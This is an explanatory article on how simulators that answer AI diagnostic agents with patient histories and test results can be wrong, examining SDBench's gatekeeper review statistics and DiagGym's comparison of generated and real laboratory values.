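# Auditing the accuracy of simulated findings given to AI diagnostic agents

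## How a simulated case answers a diagnostic agent, and how the answers can be wrong

A diagnostic agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model (LLM), that asks questions about a patient's case, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. Researchers often test such agents on simulated patients, with a second program, the simulator, answering in place of the patient, the laboratory and the hospital. The simulator works from a source case, the published case report or patient record behind the encounter. An agent's accuracy is the share of cases in which its diagnosis matches the recorded one, so a wrong answer from the simulator can change the score even when the agent stays the same.

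Older tests of medical AI mostly gave the whole case in the question, as a licensing exam does. They left out a good part of a doctor's job, which is working out what to ask. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested ten models both with the full case in view and with evidence they could get only by asking questions and ordering tests. Success was about 20% lower on average in the interactive version. The models' ranking also changed. GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 on full cases but did worse than both when it had to gather the evidence itself.

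### Why researchers simulate the patient

As Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) write in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, "No real patient can be re-examined." A patient's record holds only the answers to questions the treating doctors asked and the results of tests they ordered. If an agent asks or orders something else, the record has no answer, and somebody has to decide what the agent gets back.

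In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023) worked out how to estimate from old records how often an agent would have been wrong if it, rather than the doctors, had chosen the tests. Two assumptions can help. The first is that taking a test does not change the patient's condition, which is reasonable for a blood draw but less so for a heart catheter, which may cause bleeding. The second is that the doctors chose tests based only on information in the record. If both assumptions fail, the agent's error rate cannot be estimated from retrospective records. Von Kleist and colleagues also criticize two common shortcuts. Filling in each missing result with an average value biases the estimate. Blocking every unrecorded test also biases it, unless researchers correct for how the blocking changes the agent's choices.

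### One encounter

In an invented source case, a 52-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a day of breathlessness and a sharp pain in the right side of her chest. She flew for eleven hours six days ago, and she takes estrogen tablets and a blood-pressure pill. Her D-dimer, a blood marker of clot breakdown, is 2,300 ng/mL (normal is under 500). Her chest X-ray is clear, a CT scan of her lung arteries shows a clot, and nobody scans her legs. The diagnosis is pulmonary embolism.

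The diagnostic agent starts with one line from the source case, which says that a 52-year-old woman has been breathless and in pain since yesterday. It asks about recent travel and is told about the flight. It orders a D-dimer and gets 2,300. Both answers come from the source case. Next it orders an ultrasound of the leg veins, a sensible request because clots in the lung often start there. The source case has no such scan. Suppose the simulator reports a clot behind the left knee. The agent then skips the CT scan and gives pulmonary embolism as its diagnosis. An LLM judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a human reviewer, compares this with the recorded diagnosis and marks it correct.

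The agent reached its diagnosis partly from the leg scan, which was a synthetic finding, meaning a result that the simulator generates because the source case does not contain one. A normal scan would have fitted the record just as well. With that result, the agent might have gone on to the CT scan and reached the same diagnosis at greater cost, or it might have settled on pleurisy and been marked wrong.

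### Four designs

What the agent gets for the leg scan depends mostly on the type of simulator.

The most cautious type is replay, which returns recorded results and "not available" for anything else. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) uses one built from the hospital records of 2,400 patients, each with one of four abdominal conditions such as appendicitis. The program uses a dictionary of synonyms to match the agent's request to a recorded test. If nothing matches, it returns "NA" or a request for a different action. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) follows the same rule and returns a not-available message for any imaging or clinical study the patient never had.

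Hager and colleagues defend the gaps in their database by assuming that everything the hospital gathered during the stay is enough for a diagnosis. They add that a useful system should cope when a scanner is unavailable. Their defense seems right for an agent that thinks like the treating doctors, but an agent with a different and equally reasonable plan will repeatedly ask for missing tests and be refused. Each refusal also gives the agent a hint, because it shows that the doctors did not order that test.

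A gatekeeper is a language model that has the source case and instructions to release findings only when the agent asks for them. The best-known example is in SDBench, introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). Its gatekeeper also sees the final diagnosis. If the agent requests a test that the case lacks, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case and doesn't mark it as invented. This design would produce the clot behind the knee in the invented encounter.

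A patient agent is a language model that plays the patient and answers questions about history and symptoms. A second program usually supplies test results. In *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024), the patient agent is given the symptoms and medical history but not the diagnosis, a separate "measurement agent" returns test results, and a moderator scores the diagnostic agent's diagnosis at the end.

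Patient scripts have several kinds of gap, and builders of patient agents handle them differently. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) labels each blank in the script. The model must say it doesn't know facts the patient wouldn't know, must deny symptoms the patient doesn't have, and may invent an answer if the original transcript didn't cover the matter. Long and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the patient expresses uncertainty whenever a question matches nothing in the case. Their results program returns findings directly from the case, without a language model rewording them. A program that reported every unlisted test as normal would be inventing results, even though it might look as cautious. For example, it would report the woman's legs as normal although nobody had examined them.

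The fourth design is a world model, which is trained on real records to generate the result of a requested examination. DiagGym, from Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, generates any result from the patient's profile, the final diagnosis and the earlier results. It follows the same procedure whether or not the patient's record contains the requested result. It generates a leg scan report the same way as a blood count, by producing what tends to follow in similar records.

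Benchmarks mix these policies, sometimes within one tool set. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), one retrieval route may report a missing laboratory result as not available, while another returns a result labeled "mocked". Missing vital signs are replaced with fixed values. For named studies, the benchmark holds 132 entries that a language model wrote in advance, 130 of them with results. An accuracy figure from such a benchmark averages over real findings, refusals, default values and invented findings, so readers need to know how many of each the agent received to judge how far to trust the figure.

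### The errors

The table sorts the possible errors, with an example of each from the invented encounter.

| Error | Example | What the source case holds |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent asks about regular medicines. The patient names the blood-pressure pill and leaves out the estrogen. | Both medicines |
| Contradicted finding | The D-dimer comes back as 300 ng/mL. | 2,300 ng/mL |
| Unsupported finding | The patient mentions that her mother once had a clot in the leg. | Nothing about her family |
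| Leak | The agent orders a chest X-ray. The answer adds that a CT scan showed a clot in the lung. | The CT result, which the agent has not asked for |
| Unrequested interpretation | The X-ray report reads "clear lungs, which makes pneumonia unlikely". | Clear lungs |
| Changed answer | The agent orders the leg scan again, or meets the same case in another run, and the clot has gone. | No leg scan |

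A contradicted finding conflicts with the source case or with an earlier answer, so a leg scan whose result changes within one encounter also counts. If the result changes only between runs, each run can be coherent, but two agents that made the same request have in effect examined two different patients.

An unsupported finding is one that the source case neither states nor rules out. Whether it counts as an error depends on the simulator's job. The mother's clot is an error because the patient agent was told to keep to the record. The clot behind the knee is equally unsupported, but the gatekeeper produced it on its designers' instructions. An audit of unsupported findings therefore has to count those the simulator's rules allow separately from the rest. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a simulator for psychiatric assessment, requires any elaboration to be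 compatible with the case evidence and distinguishable from it. Telling the diagnostic agent which results are synthetic would give it the same hint as answering "not available", but the simulator could label those results in a log that the auditor can read and the agent cannot.

Some questions lead the patient agent to invent findings. If the diagnostic agent asks when the woman's leg began to swell, a compliant patient agent may supply a date even though the source case does not mention swelling. *MentalHospital* (2026) tests for this with false-premise questions, which assume something that the record does not contain.

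Leaks are hard to detect for a different reason: everything in a leak can be true. The CT scan in the table did show a clot, so a check that only compares answers with the source case would pass that answer. Finding leaks requires a record of what the agent had asked for up to that point.

Omissions are hard to judge because real patients also forget and hide things. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient agent with adjustable barriers such as poor memory, low health literacy and anxiety. Its checking program accepts a denied symptom only if the barrier set for that patient would explain the denial. Under this rule, a forgetful patient can leave out the estrogen, but the same omission counts as an error if the patient has a good memory.

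### Fidelity and realism

Fidelity is how closely the released findings match the source case or real results. Realism is whether an answer sounds like something a patient or a laboratory would produce. An answer can easily have one without the other. A simulated patient who reports "pleuritic pain and a D-dimer of 2,300" is faithful to her record but doesn't sound like a patient. If she chats about her mother's bad legs instead, the answer sounds believable even though the simulation invented that detail.

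Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues measured both realism and fidelity in a GPT-4o patient agent working from scripts of respiratory cases. To test realism, they showed 50 psychology undergraduates 20 pieces of dialogue, half from humans and half from the model. The students correctly identified 42% of the model's dialogues, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. To test fidelity, two clinical educators coded 1,094 conversation turns and found false or fabricated information in 2.8% of them and missing information in 0.31%.

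The first result has no bearing on the second. The students had no script to check the answers against, so a fluent fabrication would have helped the model pass. They also tended to answer "human" in general, which is why they identified 81% of the human dialogues correctly. The humans in those dialogues were resident doctors playing patients, so even the realism result did not come from comparing the model with real patients.

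Studies often ask reviewers to judge only realism. Schmidgall and colleagues had three people with medical degrees rate the realism of the AgentClinic dialogues, but such ratings cannot show whether the answers agreed with the case. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), physicians judged separately whether each patient turn was consistent with the source record and whether a real patient could plausibly have said it.

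Making a simulated patient more realistic can also make its answers less faithful to the record. When Mansouri and colleagues raised their communication barriers from none to the third of four levels, surface variation, their measure of how far the wording drifts from the record, rose from 0.12 to 0.63. Preservation of the facts fell from 99.6% to 93.3%. They treat this as a success, and the facts did change much less than the wording, but the more lifelike patient still got more of the facts wrong, even with a checker in place to prevent it.

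### What an answer can be checked against

There are four standards of comparison, and none of them catches everything.

The obvious way to check simulated answers is to compare them with the source case. This reveals omissions and contradictions and, with the log of requests, leaks of findings the agent did not ask for. The comparison is difficult because patients do not use the vocabulary of medical records. The checker in VeriSim splits each answer into single claims and looks up related medical terms for each before judging them. For a patient with chest pain and no diabetes, it should accept "my chest feels heavy" and reject "I take my diabetes pill". The matching has to be somewhat loose. A claim can pass if it mentions a drug in the same class as one the patient takes, so the checker could miss a wrong drug.

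An auditor can also check the simulator's answers against its own earlier ones. This comparison requires no medical knowledge and works even where the source case is blank, so it would catch the simulator giving two different results for the same leg scan. It cannot detect an invented finding that the simulator repeats consistently.

A physician can catch more kinds of error, such as an interpretation that no laboratory would print or a potassium level that no living patient would have. But a physician can only confirm that the clot behind the knee is plausible in a woman with a pulmonary embolism, and would also find a report of veins without clots plausible.

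An answer of 300 for the D-dimer is wrong because the true value is 2,300. The leg scan has no true value to look up, which is the basic difficulty with synthetic findings. Let *p* be the probability that a patient with exactly this record would have a clot in the leg. Some people with a pulmonary embolism have one and others do not, so *p* lies between 0 and 1, and neither a positive nor a negative scan result can be right or wrong on its own. Reviewers can ask whether the result is plausible, but beyond that they can only check the simulator's behavior over many cases.

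Real results from similar patients, the fourth standard, make that possible. Suppose half of comparable patients have a clot on the leg scan, but the simulator reports a clot in 95% of cases. A physician would accept each report, but the simulator would provide far more evidence for the diagnosis than real scans do. Qiu and colleagues compare the distributions of generated and real results. Zhu and colleagues train a classifier on real results and measure how well it recovers the diagnosis from simulated ones.

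Researchers can also hide a result that is in the record, ask the simulator to generate it, and compare the two values. But the patient's real result could have been somewhat different if measured again that day, so a small difference is only weak evidence that the simulator is inaccurate.

Both methods share a limit that comes from the statistics of von Kleist and colleagues. The real results come from patients whose doctors chose to order the test. Doctors scan legs that are swollen or sore, so scanned patients probably have more clots than unscanned patients, for whom the simulator has to invent an answer. The comparison can be corrected for this if the record contains the reasons for ordering the scan. But if the doctor noticed a swollen calf and never wrote it down, the comparison will favor a simulator that reports too many clots.

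## Physician review of the SDBench gatekeeper

Microsoft, which built SDBench, had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, and they flagged eight. The errors they were looking for had more to do with giving too much away than with getting the findings wrong, so the low count is less reassuring about accuracy than it looks.

### The benchmark and its scores

Nori and colleagues built SDBench from 304 clinicopathological conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These are difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, each several pages long, that the journal publishes for teaching. The diagnostic agent starts with a short abstract of the case. Each test it orders has a price, and the flat price of a physician visit covers its questions, so each agent is measured on average cost per case as well as accuracy.

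The gatekeeper runs on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Besides releasing findings only on request, it has to leave their interpretation to the agent.

Nori and colleagues also tested 21 physicians on the benchmark. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience across the group. The physicians typed their requests to the same gatekeeper in a chat window. They could not use search engines or language models, partly because the original cases are online.

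| Diagnostic agent | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 is a larger OpenAI model. MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, makes a language model (o3 in the table) play a panel of doctors who rank hypotheses, choose tests, argue against the favorite and watch the bill. The ensemble version runs several panels separately on the same case and merges their diagnoses.

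The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases. AI agents tended to do better on those than on the full set, so comparing their full-set scores with the physicians' scores probably doesn't favor the AI. Everyone used the same gatekeeper, but the mix of real and synthetic findings they received may have differed. The physicians averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. o3 spent over two and a half times as much as they did, so it probably ordered more tests that the hospital had never done and received more synthetic results.

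### From "Not Available" to synthetic findings

In an early version, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the case file lacked the requested result. Nori and colleagues dropped this because, as with replay, each refusal was a hint that the hospital had not run that test. The hint may be strong in a teaching case, because the write-up concentrates on the tests that helped reach the diagnosis.

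Replacing the refusals with synthetic findings that were not labeled as synthetic removed the hint the refusals gave. It also let a physician or a model carry out a sensible plan that differs from the hospital's.

When o4-mini wrote a synthetic finding, it had access to the diagnosis. If it made the finding too typical of the disease, a comparison with the case file would show no conflict, because the file has no value to check the finding against.

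SDBench's scores are also poorly suited to detecting synthetic findings that lean toward the recorded diagnosis. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives. Findings that lean this way therefore push every agent toward the right answer in every case and never lower a score. The gatekeeper could also err the other way by reporting too many normal results, which would hide the disease and lower the scores. The accuracy scores alone don't show which error occurred, if either did.

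### An encounter with the labels showing

Nori and colleagues print one full encounter in an appendix. Each answer has a label that is hidden from models and physicians during the test. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, and scans show thickened soft tissue around her kidneys and the large vessels of her chest and abdomen. She has Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues. MAI-DxO solved the case on June 26, 2025, the day the journal published it, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answer.

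The gatekeeper gave 21 answers. Nine carry the label "real" and 12 the label "synthetic".

Some of the 12, such as her office job, hardly matter, but others influenced the diagnosis. After three rounds of questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that also thickens tissue, and Erdheim-Chester was second. The panel called a blood test for the antibody IgG4 decisive and ordered it along with some routine blood work. The routine results were real, but the IgG4 result was a synthetic value of 62 mg/dL, inside the normal range of 4 to 86. The panel then ranked Erdheim-Chester first and IgG4-related disease third.

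Next the panel ordered a tissue biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. It had noted beforehand that foamy histiocytes with the marker CD68 but not CD1a would prove Erdheim-Chester, and that symmetrical hardening of the long bones would strongly suggest it. The gatekeeper returned synthetic results showing both findings.

In the same turn, the panel also received a real result showing a BRAF mutation in the patient's histiocytes, which is common in Erdheim-Chester disease. That result might have been enough without the two synthetic findings, so the transcript doesn't prove that they led to the correct diagnosis. But the panel ordered the BRAF test only after the invented IgG4 value had put Erdheim-Chester at the top of its list. If the gatekeeper had invented a raised IgG4 value instead, the panel might have kept the wrong diagnosis for longer or never corrected it.

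The labels are imprecise. An answer about dry eyes is labeled "synthetic" but repeats the two months of dry mouth from an earlier "real" answer. The synthetic label on the biopsy report is more puzzling, because the source case evidently includes a biopsy. A laboratory found a mutation in histiocytes, so it must have had some tissue to test. Perhaps the hospital took its sample from a different site or used different stains than the report describes. To separate the invented parts, an auditor would have to check such answers sentence by sentence against the case file.

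### What the physicians looked for

The review covered real and synthetic responses together. The physicians looked for responses that gave away the diagnosis, reported tests the agent had not ordered, interpreted findings for the agent, or supplied a decisive result too early. They flagged eight of the 508 responses. After discussing these as a group, they concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

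For the invented woman with the pulmonary embolism, the list would catch both the leak and the unrequested interpretation in the answers about her chest X-ray. It would also catch the gatekeeper giving the CT result in reply to an opening question about her symptoms, before the agent had considered a clot.

All of these are errors of disclosure, and none concerns fidelity. A contradicted finding, such as the woman's false D-dimer, would break none of the rules the physicians were checking. A careful reviewer might well flag such an answer anyway, but the physicians were not asked to look for contradictions, so a low count of disclosure errors is weak evidence that contradictions were rare.

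The physicians also judged responses one at a time, which would not reveal a bias toward the diagnosis across many responses. In the Erdheim-Chester encounter, a normal IgG4 value and hardened leg bones are each unremarkable for a patient with that disease. A reviewer could approve every synthetic finding in the transcript without knowing whether real patients' findings would fit the diagnosis so neatly. Zhu and colleagues later examined this question with similar gatekeepers built on open models.

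Reviewers could disagree even about whether an answer follows the disclosure rules. In the same encounter, the agent asked the patient whether she had had any imaging in the past few months, and the gatekeeper replied with the findings of two CT scans and an MRI. The scans had evidently been done by then, so a patient with her reports in hand could have given the same answer. But the agent never ordered the scans and paid only for the visit, so a reviewer could either accept the reply as a fair answer or object that it disclosed the results of three unordered tests.

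### Reading 8 out of 508 and 0 out of 508

Eight flags in 508 responses is a rate of 1.6%. Another 508 responses from the same gatekeeper would probably give a somewhat different count. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is 0.7% to 3.1% (exact binomial, Clopper-Pearson).

If the true rate were 3.1%, the upper end of the interval, a sample of 508 would contain eight or fewer flags only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.7%, the lower end, the sample would contain eight or more only 2.5% of the time. Rates between the two are reasonably compatible with what the physicians found. The interval extends further above the observed 1.6% than below it, as usually happens with small counts, because a rate cannot fall below zero.

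For diagnosis leaks the count is 0 out of 508, and here the textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting about two standard errors breaks down, since it gives an interval from zero to zero. The exact method still works. If each response has a probability *p* of leaking the diagnosis, the chance of seeing no leak in 508 independent responses is

(1 − *p*)^508.

The probability of finding no leaks falls to 2.5% when the leak rate per response, *p*, is 0.72%, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.7%. A quicker rule, dividing 3 by the sample size, gives a one-sided 95% limit of 0.6%. A gatekeeper that leaked the diagnosis once in every 500 responses would have a 36% chance of showing no leaks in this review. Since an encounter contains many responses, the share of encounters with a leak could be several times the rate per response.

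Both intervals assume that the responses are independent, but a case file that causes one error may cause others in the same encounter. If each encounter had 21 answers, as the printed transcript does, the 508 responses would come from about 24 encounters. Statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per encounter and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same encounter. With *m* = 21 and a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the divisor is 2. The 508 responses then carry about as much information as 254 independent ones, so the upper limit for leaks doubles to 1.4% and the interval for flagged responses widens to 0.4%–4.0%.

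Any interval describes the rate at which physicians like these would flag responses like these. It does not account for errors the reviewers missed, so this rate equals the error rate only if they catch everything on their list.

### Details missing from the preprint

The 2025 preprint describes the review only briefly. Its appendices cover ordering tests in batches, case-by-case scores and the transcript, and add nothing about the review.

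The most useful missing number is a separate flag rate for synthetic findings. Nori and colleagues had labels showing which answers were synthetic, at least in the encounter they printed, so they could presumably have calculated it. If the 508 responses had the same mix as the Erdheim-Chester encounter, about 290 were synthetic. If all eight flags were on synthetic responses, the rate would be 2.8%, with an interval from 1.2% to 5.4%. If none were, it would be zero, with an upper limit of 1.3%. If the sample had fewer synthetic responses, the first rate would be higher.

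Nori and colleagues also don't report how they chose the 508. A random sample of all encounters would support a claim about the whole benchmark better than a sample from a few cases or from encounters with one kind of agent. The kind of agent could matter because physicians ask short questions one at a time, while MAI-DxO sends up to five questions or three tests at once, and a gatekeeper might make more errors on long batches. In a separate experiment, Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO had the same 83.9% accuracy whether it sent requests singly or in batches. This suggests that batching has little effect on the score, but it doesn't show that the gatekeeper's answers were equally good.

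The overlap between reviewers' flags before the group discussion gives a rough estimate of how many problems they missed. Percent agreement is not useful for errors this rare, because two physicians who each flagged eight responses, with none in common, would still agree on 97% of the 508. Suppose that two physicians read every response independently and each flagged six, four of which were the same. Together they flagged eight. Each found four of the other's six, so each seems to catch about two thirds of the problems, and the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9. If one had instead flagged five and the other four, with only one in common, they would still have flagged eight together, but the estimated total would be 5 × 4 / 1 = 20. The eight flags in SDBench could come from a nearly complete search or from one that missed most of the problems.

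"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" does not report what happens when an agent makes the same request twice. This matters for the ensemble's 85.5% accuracy, which comes from merging several independent runs on each case. If the gatekeeper made up new synthetic findings each time, the runs may have examined slightly different patients. Merging their diagnoses would then average out some of the gatekeeper's randomness as well as the model's, a benefit unavailable to a physician who worked through a case once.

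The preprint does not estimate how the errors affected accuracy. The eight flagged responses might not have changed any diagnosis. But a single invented result that breaks no rule can decide a case, and the reviewers would not have flagged it.

### The version in *Science*

The study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, after peer review, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*. The new scores on the 304 journal cases were 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. This time the physicians could consult reference materials, which addresses an objection to the comparison noted in the preprint. Their score was well above the earlier 19.9%, but the set of cases had also changed, so the increase can't be attributed to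 the references alone.

The new version also has 325 encounters from a database of emergency department records, on which MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. These cases are more ordinary than the journal's, but all of them ended in admission to the hospital. The benchmark therefore still lacks patients who were well enough to go home, whose cases would offer the best chance of catching a gatekeeper that makes people look too ill.

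Criticism in the press has mostly concerned the difference between a simulation and a clinic. IBTimes UK cites researchers who cautioned that a controlled simulation cannot reproduce the human side of bedside care. Yildirim notes that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agrees that any use in practice would first need clinical testing. The next test will take place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The tool will triage patients in emergency waiting rooms, with no gatekeeper between it and the patient. But triage is a different task from working out a rare diagnosis, and success there would be little evidence of whether the synthetic findings behind the 83.2% were accurate.

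Nori, Daswani and colleagues write on the project's website, *SDBench*, that those findings are still part of the benchmark. They have also published the gatekeeper's code and prompts, which makes an outside audit much easier. The journal cases require a license and the hospital records require credentials, but five wholly synthetic cases come free with the code. With those five, an outsider could order the same test, one missing from the case, a hundred times and count how often the result is abnormal.

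## DiagGym: generated test results compared with real ones

The physicians who reviewed SDBench had no real values to compare with the gatekeeper's synthetic findings. With a world model, auditors can hide real results from the model and compare them with the results it generates. *Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the current, retitled version of the DiagGym paper, made this comparison on 35,548 examination records.

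DiagGym did well with both GPT-4o and physicians as judges. Qiu and colleagues also prompted general-purpose and medical language models to do the same job, and those results are more useful to auditors. GPT-4o accepted around 90% of the simulated patients from three of these models, while physicians accepted between 44% and 74%.

### Training on hospital records

Qiu and colleagues trained DiagGym on MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from one American hospital. They split each record into a patient profile and a chronological list of examinations. The profile comes from the discharge note, which doctors write at the end of the stay, and includes the patient's complaint, medical history and final diagnosis. The list starts with the physical examination, followed by laboratory tests, cultures and scans from the day before admission. The researchers left out patients whose medical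 history already included the diagnosis, because many had come from another hospital with most of the testing done.

The 114,239 training records cover 4,897 diseases. The model, which started as the small open language model Qwen2.5-7B, had to write each result in turn from everything that came before it. In symbols,

*e*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ, *B*).

Here *B* is the patient profile, including the diagnosis, *E*ₜ is the list of earlier examinations and their results, *a*ₜ₊₁ is the examination the agent has just requested, Φ is the model, and *e*ₜ₊₁ is the result it generates. For the invented woman with the pulmonary embolism, *B* includes her flight, her tablets and the embolism, and *E*ₜ includes the D-dimer of 2,300 and the clear chest X-ray. If *a*ₜ₊₁ is an ultrasound of the leg veins, *e*ₜ₊₁ is a report that describes a clot or clear veins.

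The model treats all results as text, even numbers. Training adjusts it to reduce the sum, over all the examinations in a record, of

−log Φ(real result | request, earlier results, profile).

This penalty is larger when the model gave the real result a lower probability. Suppose half of the scanned patients with records like the woman's had a clot in the leg. The model then gets the lowest average penalty by giving a clot a probability of one half, and over many patients it would report about the right number of clots.

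The prompted models had different instructions, which asked for the "most likely" results. A model that followed them literally would report a clot in every such patient if the probability of a clot was above one half.

### Single results and whole chains

Qiu and colleagues took one unused case for each of 863 diseases for the evaluation. A case has about 41 examination records on average, including 28 laboratory results and nine physical examination findings. Choosing one case per disease stops common illnesses from dominating the average, but it gives rare diseases far more weight than they have in a hospital.

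The first measure, step-level similarity, scores each generated result from 0 to 5 for how closely it matches the real one. If the woman's real D-dimer is 2,300 and the model generates 2,100, the two values mean the same to a doctor, so the generated result should score 4 or 5. A generated value of 300 should score 0 or 1.

Full-chain consistency is a single pass-or-fail grade for all of a patient's generated results. A chain should fail if, for example, the gallbladder is absent on a CT scan but contains stones on a later ultrasound.

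The model also receives different inputs under the two measures. When it generates the twentieth result for the similarity score, it receives the 19 real results that came before, so an early mistake can't affect later scores. The real twentieth result is also a fair comparison, because it belongs to a patient with exactly those 19 results.

For the consistency score, the model instead receives its own earlier results, as it would in an encounter with a diagnostic agent, so errors can accumulate. If each new result independently had a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier, about a third of 41-result chains would contain a contradiction.

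Errors can also accumulate without any contradiction. Suppose the model generates a low hemoglobin level for a patient whose real level was normal. It might then generate a low iron level, and then an endoscopy report with a bleeding ulcer. Each result is plausible given the last, so the chain could pass a consistency check, but the simulated patient now has a disease the real one did not have.

Measuring this drift requires using the same accuracy score with real inputs and with generated ones. *EHRWorld* (2026), which introduces another world model trained on hospital records, divides accuracy over a whole generated sequence by accuracy one step at a time. Its trained model kept more of its accuracy than the prompted models did. Qiu and colleagues measured similarity only with real inputs and consistency only with generated ones, so their scores can't show how far DiagGym's patients drift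 from the real ones.

The paper includes a step-by-step comparison for one patient, a woman with painless jaundice from a mass blocking her bile duct. DiagGym generated a bilirubin of 6.7 mg/dL, while the real value was 4.3. Both are far above the normal limit of 1.5, and either would point a doctor toward the bile duct. DiagGym also generated a white cell count of 7.4, which is within the normal range, while the real count was 12.6. It described her eyes as free of jaundice, although her doctors had found them yellow.

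Qiu and colleagues conclude that the numerical differences don't alter the clinical interpretation, which seems right for the main diagnosis. The eye examination is still a contradicted finding, which is strange because the profile given to DiagGym says the patient had jaundice. The white cell count could matter too. In a patient with a blocked bile duct, a raised count can be a sign of infection, and a result of 7.4 would give an agent less reason to look for infection.

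### The spread of laboratory values

Because even similar patients vary, Qiu and colleagues also compared the overall spread of generated values with that of real values for 24 common laboratory measurements. This time the model received the profile but no earlier results.

The comparison measures closeness with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift that would turn one set of values into the other. If three patients have potassium levels of 3, 4 and 5 and the simulator gives them 4, 5 and 6, the distance is 1. If it gives them 5, 3 and 4, the distance is zero, even though all three patients got the wrong value.

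Normalized variance measures how much the values differ from one another. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean, which is about 0.04 for potassium levels of 3, 4 and 5. A simulator that gave every patient a level of 4 would score zero.

| Source of results | Wasserstein distance from real results | Normalized variance |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | – | 5.31 |
| DiagGym | 0.128 | 3.46 |
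| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.336 | 24.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.839 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.680 | 20.18 |
| MedGemma-27B | 16.936 | 18.70 |

The variance of generated results should be close to the real patients' 5.31, although Qiu and colleagues mark higher variance as better. DeepSeek-v3's patients vary far too much and Qwen2.5-72B's too little. DiagGym comes closest, with about a third less variance than the real results. Each figure is an average over 24 measurements, and a few tests probably account for most of it. Potassium varies little from one patient to the next, while creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases, can rise a hundredfold. DiagGym could therefore match the real variance badly on most of the measurements without much effect on its score.

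Qiu and colleagues rescale the values so that tests in different units can be averaged together. However, their printed formula uses one mean and spread for the generated values and another for the real ones, so it is unclear how large an error a distance of 0.128 represents. The formula casts less doubt on the ranking, because DiagGym leads the next-best model by about tenfold.

Generated values with the same spread as real ones also may not indicate the right disease. But when Zhu and colleagues later tested the public version of DiagGym, they found that its laboratory results kept roughly 70–82% of the diagnostic signal in real ones.

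### GPT-4o and three physicians

GPT-4o scored similarity and consistency on the 863 cases. Three physicians scored both on a random sample of 100 instances, which included no outputs from Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, the physicians' similarity score is an average, and their consistency score is the share of chains that at least two of the three passed.

| Simulator | Similarity, GPT-4o | Similarity, physicians | Consistency, GPT-4o | Consistency, physicians |
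|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 3.57 | 4.49 | 96.9% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 2.58 | 4.09 | 88.8% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.50 | 3.97 | 92.4% | 44% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.44 | 3.89 | 89.9% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.18 | – | 81.6% | – |

GPT-4o and the physicians ranked the simulators in the same order on similarity, but the physicians gave scores 0.9 to 1.5 points higher. Their consistency scores were close for DiagGym but far apart for the prompted models, which GPT-4o scored higher. GPT-4o ranked Qwen2.5-72B second on consistency, while the physicians ranked it last.

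The samples differ, but chance in drawing the 100 instances can't explain gaps this large. The exact 95% interval around the physicians' 44% for Qwen2.5-72B is 34% to 54%, and the interval around their 54% for DeepSeek-v3 is 44% to 64%. One harsh reviewer doesn't explain the gaps either. The third physician was the strictest on every simulator, but even the most lenient passed only 58% of DeepSeek-v3's chains and 46% of Qwen2.5-72B's.

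The instructions probably explain a good part of the difference between GPT-4o's judgments and the physicians'. GPT-4o was told to use "lenient" criteria and to fail a chain only for clear, serious errors. It was also given the patient's real results and told to pass a chain similar to them. The physicians had to consider contradictions, medical common sense, and whether the findings were as severe as they should be.

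The physicians commented that, among the prompted models, DeepSeek-v3 often extrapolated from the diagnosis and history to findings that were too severe, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added false positives with little connection to the main diagnosis. If a chain exaggerates every sign of the same disease, its results don't contradict each other, and GPT-4o's prompt gives a judge little basis for failing it.

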